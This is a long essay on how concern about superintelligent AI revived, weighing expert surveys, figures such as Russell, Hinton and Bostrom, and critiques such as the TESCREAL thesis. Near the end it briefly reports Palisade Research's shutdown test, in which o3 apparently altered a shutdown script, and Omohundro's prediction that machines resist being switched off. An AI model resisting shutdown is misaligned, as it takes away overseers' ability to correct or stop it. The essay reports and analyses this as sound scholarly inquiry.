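Russell was impressed by the program, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed." He also explained why it failed at some games. A person who finds a locked door thinks of fetching the key and unlocking it, but the program worked only in single small movements, so it made no progress at games that required planning many steps ahead. He thought that if researchers solved this and two or three similar problems, there might be no major obstacle left before human-level AI.

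Most of the people who had made the advances did not share his worry. In 2015 Ng, who had helped to start Google's deep learning research, compared fear of evil superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton was more pessimistic but saw little urgency. In a conversation described in Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom, he said that human-level AI would arrive no earlier than 2070 and that he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he continued his research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". The successes of 2012 to 2015 had not persuaded him to stop, although he knew the work might end badly.

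### How Stuart Russell became convinced

Russell had long before raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls a David Lodge novel in which somebody asks a panel of literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. The theorists are dismayed because they have never thought about it. Russell realised that AI researchers would react in much the same way if asked "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook with a section on the question but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, he found that many people had begun to think superhuman AI might be bad, but most of them were outside the field.

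By 2013 he was convinced that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas in public at an art museum in south London, to an audience of mostly retired people. He asked them to imagine that an alien civilisation had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. He thought people would panic at such news, yet they hardly reacted to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI.

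Russell does not name a single event that convinced him, but the slides of his talk *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* show how he reasoned. He begins with rapid advances in speech, vision and learning by trial and error. He explains that once a technology becomes good enough to use, small improvements are worth billions, so companies have begun an arms race. But his case that AI is dangerous comes from arguments that others had already made, including Good's intelligence explosion, the paperclip example and instrumental convergence.

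He also rejects the idea that superintelligence is "right around the corner". He writes that few AI researchers believed this, but that breakthroughs are hard to predict and a more than negligible chance of superintelligence in the medium term is reason enough to start work. That reasoning does not depend on any particular breakthrough, though each one makes the possibility harder to dismiss.

Russell told Quanta Magazine that the community had refined its arguments over the previous few years, and that he found the argument about machines with slightly wrong goals the most convincing. It seems that progress made an old question urgent for him and that he found his answer in these arguments. He also does not fit the progress view neatly, because he had not made the recent advances. He had worked mostly on rational decision-making and probability, and some deep learning researchers saw him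 as representing an older kind of AI.

### From a film review to Musk's gift

On 19 April 2014 the *Huffington Post* published an article by Russell, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and the cosmologist Max Tegmark, prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind is copied into a computer. *The Independent* ran a version on 1 May. The four scientists wrote that research was progressing rapidly and mentioned self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and digital assistants such as Siri, but not the image-recognition contest or Atari. They also cited Good and Vinge, and complained that there was little serious research on the danger outside four small non-profit institutes, one of them Bostrom's.

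*Superintelligence* came out in July, so it cannot have prompted the article, although Bostrom's earlier papers and institute may have contributed. Musk also voiced concern before the book appeared, saying in June that he had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might have a dangerous outcome. In August he recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

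In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. Russell drafted the open letter that followed. The signatories said they were writing because progress in AI had made it "timely" to study how to make the technology beneficial, and they named the AAAI panel of 2009 as a similar earlier effort. Thousands of people signed. Musk was the 37th, and days after the meeting he announced his $10 million gift.

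By the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for a share of Musk's money, according to Quanta Magazine. In July the institute gave about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, to 37 projects. The applications show that many researchers were willing to work on the subject, but some may have been more interested in the funding than in the danger.

Because these events came so close together, their order alone cannot show how much each mattered. The longer sequence is more informative. In the table below, "yes" means the explanation would lead us to expect the event, "no" means the event counts against the explanation, and a dash means the explanation gives little reason to expect either outcome.

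| Event | Online circle | Argument | Patrons | Progress | Older ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes and papers on the danger, 2000 to 2008 | Yes | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| AAAI panel sees little danger, 2009 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Oxford workshop on Bostrom's draft, 2011 | – | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Makers of the 2012 result raise no alarm | – | – | – | No | – |
| Russell convinced by 2013 | – | Yes | – | Yes | No |
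| Open letter and Musk's gift, 2015 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The first row is the most serious problem for the progress view, because the founding work came before deep learning, when AI researchers themselves found their results disappointing. The founders could have been responding to progress in computers rather than in AI, since Vinge and Bostrom based their dates on hardware and Deep Blue had won its chess match in 1997. But hardware had been improving steadily since the 1960s, so this does not explain why people organised around 2000 and not in 1985. The spread of the internet fits that date better.

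The view does much better at explaining why AI researchers became more receptive after 2012. Bostrom had given talks and published papers on superintelligence for over ten years before that, with little effect on these researchers.

Ethan Fast and Horvitz found a similar pattern in *New York Times* articles about AI from 1986 to 2016. Discussion of AI had risen sharply since 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, though worry about losing control had grown in recent years. The rise began about three years before the image-recognition result, so deep learning cannot have started it, although other products may have. Interest in AI also seems to have brought more hope than fear, which counts against the view that progress leads naturally to alarm.

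### What AI researchers told the surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about the future of AI: people at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. They received 170 replies from 549 invitations. They defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* gives the median answers as a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

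Those answers depend heavily on who replied. Seventy-two of them came from the conference on general AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in 2012, which naturally attracted people who took the idea seriously. This group gave an average chance of 24% that the long-run result for humanity would be "extremely bad". The most cited researchers gave 8%, but only 29 of the 100 replied.

In 2016 Etzioni published a poll of his own to show that experts did not share Bostrom's fears. He asked 193 fellows of the AAAI when people would achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, and 80 answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni regarded anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted the last two groups, 92.5% of the replies, as evidence that superintelligence was not a serious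 concern.

Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that the poll had no question about danger. Russell had taken part and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. They added that the same results could have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, more than half of the most cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

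Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but stood by his data. Dafoe and Russell's reply seems right about what the poll could show. Someone can expect superintelligence in fifty years and want work on its safety to begin now, as people do with climate change. But they relied on about fifteen or more people out of 100, and researchers who cared about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

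The AI researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues have run larger surveys of people who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a higher standard than the one Müller and Bostrom used.

| Survey by Grace and colleagues | Replies | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
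|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |

Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the expected date moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of the danger did not change. Progress apparently led many researchers to expect powerful AI sooner, but did not lead the typical researcher to think it more dangerous. The dates also depend heavily on how the question is framed. The 2023 survey included a closely related question about automating every occupation instead of every task, and the 50% date for that was 2116.

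Most of the rise in researchers' support for safety research came before ChatGPT. Just under half of those surveyed in 2016 thought that society should give it a higher priority, compared with 69% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Progress in AI over the six years to 2022 might explain the rise, but so might the grants, papers and conference workshops on AI safety in that period.

### What changed after 2022

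Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Language models impressed him because they seemed to know far more than any person despite having far fewer connections than a human brain. He also pointed out that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately, while people pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. Turing had imagined something similar in 1951, but engineers were already using the method Hinton described.

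Hinton's case is the best evidence for the progress view. He had discussed the danger with Bostrom by 2015, so he already knew the argument. No patron funded his concern, and he gave up a job to speak about it. The main change was in what the machines could do. His views on timing had changed much more than his views on control, since he had already remarked in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

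Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, also became much more worried after ChatGPT. In May 2023, he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. LeCun did not sign. He thought that language models were far from human intelligence and that people could design more advanced machines to be safe when they were able to build them. The three men had seen the same progress and knew the field equally well, so an expert's alarm also depends on whether he thinks that current methods lead to human-level AI and that people will be able to control the result.

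Concern had also spread inside the companies. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, including the loss of control of AI systems. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it. Some of the employees had joined the companies to work on safety, so the letter is not clear evidence that working closely with powerful AI leads people to fear it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had been writing about the danger for years before he joined OpenAI in 2022.

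## The view that the concern continues an older ideology, and whether origins count against it

Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about superintelligence long before any machine gave them much reason to. Several critics say the worry came with an ideology both men already held. The critics disagree about which ideology it was, whether its followers were sincere, and what to conclude from its history. Not all of them think that history makes the worry mistaken.

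### Gebru and Torres on TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm that AI systems do, helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until 2020. Émile Torres, a philosopher, took part in the movements described here for about ten years before turning against them, and co-wrote the history of existential risk with Beard. In 2024 Gebru and Torres published a paper that asks why companies want to build general AI at all. They attribute this goal to seven movements that they say descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.

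Torres made the name TESCREAL from the movements' initials, in roughly the order the movements appeared, according to Torres's June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Letters | Movement | Main idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | Technology should overcome human biological limits | The word in 1957, the movement in the late 1980s |
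| E | Extropianism | Transhumanism with a strong belief in free markets | 1988 |
| S | Singularitarianism | The singularity is coming, and people should help to bring about a good one | About 2000 |
| C | Cosmism | People will merge with machines and spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto of 2010 |
| R | Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason better | Blogs from 2006, LessWrong in 2009 |
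| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good | 2009 |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Early 2010s |

According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres offer as evidence that the movements share an ancestry and many members, that all mix hopes of utopia with fears of apocalypse, that discriminatory attitudes are common in them, and that billionaires such as Musk, Thiel and Moskovitz have given them enormous sums. The link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, which began in the 1990s when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation.

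The evidence about membership is strong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians' email list and took part in most of the later movements. The link to Huxley is weaker, because he died more than ten years before the Extropians started their magazine, and their use of his word does not show that they took their ideas from him. Transhumanists also say that individuals should decide for themselves whether to use such technologies, whereas many early eugenicists wanted governments to decide who could have children.

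Gebru and Torres doubt that this difference is very significant. In Truthdig, Torres quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which says that less intelligent people might have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Torres does not mention that Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow for this to matter. But Bostrom was interested in breeding for intelligence, and *Superintelligence* contains a table that estimates how much choosing among embryos could raise a child's IQ.

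The dates also count against the thesis as an explanation of the revival. Four of the seven movements took shape only after 2005, so they cannot have started a revival that began around 2000. Only transhumanism and its two early offshoots are old enough, and the online circle's own members would readily admit a connection to those.

Another difficulty is that Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the movements as a "TESCREAList". This puts Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of advanced AI, in the same group as the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks developing it is a moral obligation. Torres replies that both men expect technology to bring a wonderful future and disagree only about the chance of disaster. That seems right, but then the shared ideology explains why AI matters so much to both of them, and something else has to explain why only one of them is afraid. Brennan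 asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all. It is somewhat informative about what these people hope for, but much less so about why some of them are worried.

### Worried people outside the movements

In 1960 Wiener asked scientists to think about machines escaping control, and in 1970 Good called for an association to work on safeguards. Neither could have learned the idea from Extropians. More recent cases are harder to judge, because people who took up the concern after 2014 had usually heard Bostrom's arguments.

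Gebru has treated at least one such person as a convert. When Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited Bostrom, she tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. Bengio had spent his career on neural networks and had no history in any of the seven movements. Someone who cites an argument may just have found it convincing. If citing Bostrom makes someone a member, nobody can worry about AI and remain outside the bundle, so no example could count against the thesis.

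In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Steve Bannon, whose broadcasts have long attacked transhumanism. The institute belongs to the movements Torres describes, but several signatories plainly do not, and they cannot have wanted the ban to protect a posthuman future.

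Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a particular use but cannot properly test one meant to do everything. Many people who fear losing control of AI would agree. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build only systems with well-defined uses, mostly because of harm that AI already does.

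### What research on AI safety leaves out

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro start from the eugenics thesis and look for its effects in published research. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it central. Silva and Oduro think this omission comes from the movement's intellectual roots.

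The count does not show that, because of how they defined the categories. Each paper could have only one main category. They defined safety as work on problems such as misuse and loss of control, and ethics as work on harms such as discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore almost always count as ethics, whatever its authors believed.

Race is also a rare subject in technical AI research. Of the 254 papers that the study identifies as focused on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences. This leaves about 114 among the roughly 67,600 papers at the other seven conferences, or about one in 600. At that rate, a group the size of the safety literature would include about four. The difference between four and none is too small to support a theory about eugenics, especially since the definitions make none the likely result.

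Silva has better evidence for the more modest claim that safety research has drawn attention away from people AI harms today. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Under most AI companies' safety frameworks, the company must act if a model could help make biological weapons, but not if it discriminates against Black users on a large scale. The chipmaker Nvidia and the AI company Cohere are exceptions.

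Hinton defended this order of priorities in 2023, when he told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone who isn't a transhumanist can also think that everyone dying would be worse than discrimination. But of the two, only discrimination by AI systems is certain, so the ranking depends on how likely extinction is.

### Bostrom's email of 1996

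The most damaging piece of evidence about the early circle is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list when he was 23. In it he said he liked blunt statements, the more repugnant the better, provided they were logically correct. His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought was true. He added that most people would hear it as an expression of hatred, and used a racist slur to show what they would think he meant.

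The email came from years of the list's archives that members had agreed to keep private. In Torres's account in Truthdig, Torres discovered it and Bostrom then apologised. Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, explaining that he had heard someone was searching the archives for embarrassing material. He wrote that he completely repudiated it, that the slur was repulsive, and that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He also said that it did not represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his 1996 statement that he thought the sentence was true.

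The apology made matters worse for some readers. Bostrom said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was deeply unfair and could lead to differences in ability. But he did not say whether genes also contribute to differences between racial groups, explaining that he was not an expert and would leave the question to others. Torres objected that he had apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim about intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of that movement's main organisations, condemned his words as reprehensible, and members of the movement argued about the apology online for weeks. Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened the investigation that ended that August. Bostrom later complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" that distracted him from what was important.

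The email supports the claim that racist ideas about intelligence had a place in the early transhumanist circle, and that a leading member held one. It is much weaker evidence about the concern with AI, because Bostrom's 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky is about whether intelligent machines would have good motives, and neither man's argument depends on beliefs about race. The email is a good reason to be wary of Bostrom's judgement about which human qualities technology should improve.

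### Gleiberman and the Trojan horse

Mollie Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls that movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman accuses its leaders of deliberate deception, saying they used talk of safety and global welfare to win money and political support for technologies they had always wanted.

Her account starts with a 2002 strategy paper by James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, who advised other transhumanists to give up their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. Gleiberman thinks that transhumanists then presented their aims as charity. Some said that the technologies would save lives. In 2002, for instance, the Singularity Institute told donors that superintelligence was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money, because it could solve problems such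 as cancer and world hunger. Others stressed the danger of extinction, a tactic Gleiberman calls inoculation. This worked better, because people who admit that a technology is dangerous seem less naive about it and can ask for money to develop it safely.

She also traces where money for AI safety went. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 to reduce the risks of AI, and five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and started a race to build larger models. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, received part of a $1.1 million safety grant in 2018, a year after co-founding a company that later made robots to replace warehouse workers.

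The grants show that money meant for safety sometimes went to people who were also building more capable AI, but not that the donors wanted to speed up that work. One test of sincerity is whether people said the same things among themselves as in public, and the email archives help with this. In 1998, four years before Hughes wrote his paper, Bostrom was already arguing that a superintelligence needed safeguards, and he was writing for other transhumanists, who needed no reassurance. Yudkowsky lost standing among people who wanted to build general AI when he stopped trying to build it and worked on safety instead. It is also hard to see promotion of the technology in his 2023 call for governments to shut down large AI projects and, if necessary, bomb data centres that broke the ban.

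Bostrom fits Gleiberman's description better because he did want superintelligence, but he said so openly. In 2015, a year after his book came out, he told the *Washington Post* that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nearly all of Gleiberman's evidence comes from texts that transhumanists published under their own names, so they do not seem to have hidden their views.

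Her argument about inevitability is more persuasive. Bostrom has said that superintelligent AI will come unless some disaster destroys us first. If so, the only choice is whether to build it well or badly, and a law against building it is not worth discussing. Yet he also warned that people might never build it, so he must have thought they had some choice. For many years most people in the field paid little attention to stopping AI altogether, probably partly because of their hopes for the technology. This changed after 2022, when some of the most worried began to campaign for pauses and bans.

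Hughes rejects this criticism. He and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh wrote an essay that called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory and asked the political left to develop its own futurism. They were still making the case in July 2025, in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* Hughes has an obvious interest in defending transhumanism, but his career also shows that the movement included people who cared about equality, as his strategy paper recommended, and who did not make the risk of extinction their main cause.

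### Cremer and Kemp on the field's definitions

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from inside it. She was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. When they released the first version of their paper in 2021, they reported that colleagues had worried it would cost them and their institutions funding.

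In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that one "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom founded the field. The approach combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future often matter most in deciding what to do. Their evidence is mainly textual. They find the approach in Bostrom's definitions, his most cited papers and nearly every popular book on the subject. They also point out that Holden Karnofsky, an important funder, has expressed similar views.

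Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe has odd consequences. It covers any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest physically possible control over nature. If people lived in peace and equality on Earth for the next billion years but made no major technical progress, they would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as they would if they died out in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put these two futures in the same category.

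Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem by referring only to the loss of humanity's "potential". He proposed that people first make themselves safe, then take as long as they need to work out what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that this is the wrong order, because nobody can tell which events would destroy humanity's potential without some idea of what it is. They suggest separating the study of what could cause extinction from the ethical question of what kind of future would be good.

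Cremer and Kemp also argue that the people who hold these views are unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of those who replied were men. But they say that an unrepresentative view may still be true. They object to letting a small group decide which risks everyone else should run, and this objection holds even if the group is right about AI.

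Defenders can answer that people can fear advanced AI without accepting the techno-utopian approach. A machine that killed everyone would kill the eight billion people now alive, and almost any ethical theory condemns that. Cremer and Kemp reject the ideology but share part of the concern. They agree about extinction, and they describe developing advanced AI as especially risky. One of their complaints about Ord's book *The Precipice* is that it recommends research on safe AI instead of delaying or stopping the technology.

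Their criticism is a more serious objection to ranking AI above other dangers. They think writers put AI ahead of climate change partly because it is easier to tell a complete story in which AI kills everyone. There is much less evidence about superintelligence than about the climate, so its rank depends more on the imagination and values of whoever makes the list. That does not show the risk is small, but it is a good reason to ask people with other values for their estimates.

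### The religious reading

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books on AI with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world and found the same pattern in both. The writers are unhappy with the present world, expect a radical break with it soon, and look forward to a new world in which people have new and perfect bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil, for example, expected people to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped roboticists win prestige and research money.

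The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied how people talk about AI online, including those who fear it. One of her cases is Roko's basilisk, named after Roko, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008. In 2010 Roko suggested on LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to create it. Some readers found this very distressing, and Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for years. Singler compared the idea with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Yudkowsky, however, later said that he had never thought Roko's argument worked, and that he had deleted the post because he thought it wrong to spread an idea that might hurt people.

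Grba (2025) is more hostile. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, he traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies, and repeats the description of the singularity as "the rapture of the geeks".

Geraci's evidence fits the hopeful side of transhumanism much better than the fearful side, because most of the writers he studied were optimists. The fearful side has religious echoes too, such as Musk's remark that AI researchers are "summoning the demon". But end-time prophecies usually promise that the faithful will be saved, and believers do not normally try to prevent the end. Bostrom promised nobody salvation and asked for research to prevent the disaster. In this respect his warnings are closer to warnings about nuclear war, which can also sound apocalyptic but rest on the known effects of bombs.

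The habit of moving the predicted date is a more awkward resemblance to religion. Good first expected his machine in 1978, then by 2000, and Yudkowsky also came to expect the singularity much later than he first had. Religious groups have often set a new date after a prophecy failed. But engineers do the same with fusion power, so what matters in each case is whether the forecaster had a reason for the new date. Bostrom reasonably revised his view in 2008 after seeing how little progress there had been in software.

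### When a belief's history counts against it

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is a genetic fallacy. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity. His motives do not make the methods invalid, and researchers now use them to measure racial discrimination.

A belief's history can still matter. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came from such a pill, you should stop trusting it, because you would have believed the same thing if Napoleon had won. But you should not conclude that he won. You would need evidence that does not come from the pill, which a history book would provide.

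The same reasoning applies to AI. For example, a reader might think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that advanced AI poses a serious danger. She then hears that a group of clever people has studied the subject for years and is very worried. She should multiply her odds by how many times more likely the group would be to worry if the danger were real than if it were not.

| What the reader believes about the group | Her odds | Chance of serious danger |
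|---|---|---|
| She has not heard of it | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Ten times likelier to worry if the danger is real | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Twice as likely to worry if the danger is real | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Would worry just as much either way | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The same, but a separate test gives a result five times likelier if the danger is real | 5 to 9 | 36% |

At first she trusts the group, and her estimate rises to 53%. Then she reads Gebru and Torres and decides that the group's members would have worried in any case, because their ideology included the belief that superintelligence would decide the fate of the universe. Her estimate falls back to 10% but no lower, because the group's opinion is no longer evidence either way. To go below 10%, she would have to think the group was more likely to worry if there was no danger than if there was, and none of the critics gives a reason for that. The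 last row shows that evidence from elsewhere has its full effect even if the group's opinion has none.

A real case is the claim that machines will resist people who try to switch them off. Omohundro made this prediction in 2008 at a conference full of people who hoped to build general AI. The fact that they found it plausible is weak evidence, for the reasons the critics give. Palisade Research's shutdown test of 2025 is better evidence. Palisade's researchers were already worried about AI, and this may have affected their choice of test and how they described it. But o3, the model Palisade tested, could have left the shutdown script alone in every run, whatever the researchers hoped to find. Researchers at Google DeepMind who doubted Palisade's interpretation found its weakness by running a similar experiment, and they didn't need to know anything about the ideology of Palisade's researchers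 to do so.

Arguments that a reader can check are similar. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a machine with almost any goal would find resources and survival useful. Grba writes that the book relies on the premise that intelligent beings seek to dominate because natural selection shaped animals that way, but evolution plays no part in Bostrom's argument. The argument may still be wrong, as Gallow's work suggests, but a critic has to find the mistake in it.

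The history of the concern matters much more when a claim has little other support. Bostrom said that his estimate of at least a 25% chance of existential disaster was subjective, so a reader has only his judgement to go on and can reasonably ask what formed it. His survey with Müller gives some idea of how much people's backgrounds might affect such estimates. People at the conference on general AI thought an extremely bad outcome three times as likely as the most cited AI researchers did, though they may also have known more about the question. Origins also matter for judgements of value, such as how much the lives of people who may never exist should count, because no experiment can correct them.

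Some critics offer both kinds of argument. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks the ideology of technology billionaires, but he also argues that exponential trends in technology end and that settling Mars is far harder than its supporters admit. The strength of the last two objections does not depend on the past of transhumanists.

The same question about independence applies to the critics. Grba takes much of his account of existential risk studies from Cremer and Kemp, who cite Beard and Torres for the view that the field began with Bostrom. Silva and Oduro take the link to eugenics from Gebru and Torres. The critics' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests. Reassurance from AI companies has a similar weakness, because an employee with valuable shares has a reason to believe that the products are safe whether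 or not they are. Such an employee's opinion is weak evidence, though their test results are useful if other people can repeat them.

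## How much of the revival depended on Bostrom

Bostrom's critics give him nearly as much credit as his admirers do. Cremer and Kemp call him the founder of the study of existential risk, and they don't mean it as praise. But there were at least five things he could have done for the revival, and it may have been much easier to replace him in some than in others:

- having the ideas first;
- stating them rigorously;
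- making them respectable;
- spreading them;
- creating posts for other people.

### Having the ideas first

Bostrom has the weakest claim to the first of these. Good described the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky wrote about how to design a machine's goals before Bostrom did at any length, and Omohundro explained why a machine might resist being switched off. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, writes that *Superintelligence* "is not intended as a treatise of deep originality". Bostrom's most original contribution was probably the category of existential risk, which included AI as one danger among many.

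Being first also achieved very little, because a field does not develop when people keep starting again. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig published an article in the journal *Futures*, the first half of which was mostly about the threats that powerful AI might pose to humanity. According to Harris's *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), it received only seven citations before 2007. Harris was studying a related question, whether machines could deserve rights, and found that people often took it up without knowing that others had.

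### Others who raised the alarm

Several people better known than Bostrom wrote about the subject between 2000 and 2005. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* in April 2000, after a conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups could make them without rare materials. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous research. The article attracted wide attention, but Joy never turned it into a book or an institute. His proposal that scientists stop work also gave worried readers little to study.

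In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave our civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. He worried most about biological threats, and bet that an attack or accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by 2020. Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal and had much more authority among scientists than Bostrom, but AI was a small part of his book. He helped found an institute only after Price introduced him to Tallinn.

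Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At that figure, a physics experiment with a one in ten million chance per year of destroying the world has an expected cost of $60 million a year. He thought people should weigh this cost against the value of the research. Posner included superintelligent robots among the possible catastrophes, but spent much more time on asteroids, bioterrorism and climate change. He proposed new bodies to review risky science, but few people seem to have taken up the idea.

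Two books published in 2005 were mainly about intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would merge with them. He discussed the dangers at length but rejected Joy's remedy. The book was a bestseller, and in 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which taught executives and entrepreneurs about new technologies. In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, who had tried to build artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, predicted that people who wanted to build godlike machines would fight people who wanted to stop them, and that billions would die. He did not describe any research that might prevent this, and no organisation came out of the book.

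These five authors show that the subject could reach the public without Bostrom, but none of them set up a group to work on controlling AI during those years. Kurzweil had by far the most readers, but his confidence may have made it harder for scientists to take the danger seriously.

### Stating the argument rigorously

Two writers set out parts of the argument precisely before Bostrom's book. Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), used a measure of intelligence that he had developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter:

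intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2⁻ᴷ × V

V is the reward the machine can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. A machine scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simple ones count for more. For example, an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. But the definition covers any machine, and a high score doesn't mean that its goals are good. At the end of the thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and that people should prepare for it. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind.

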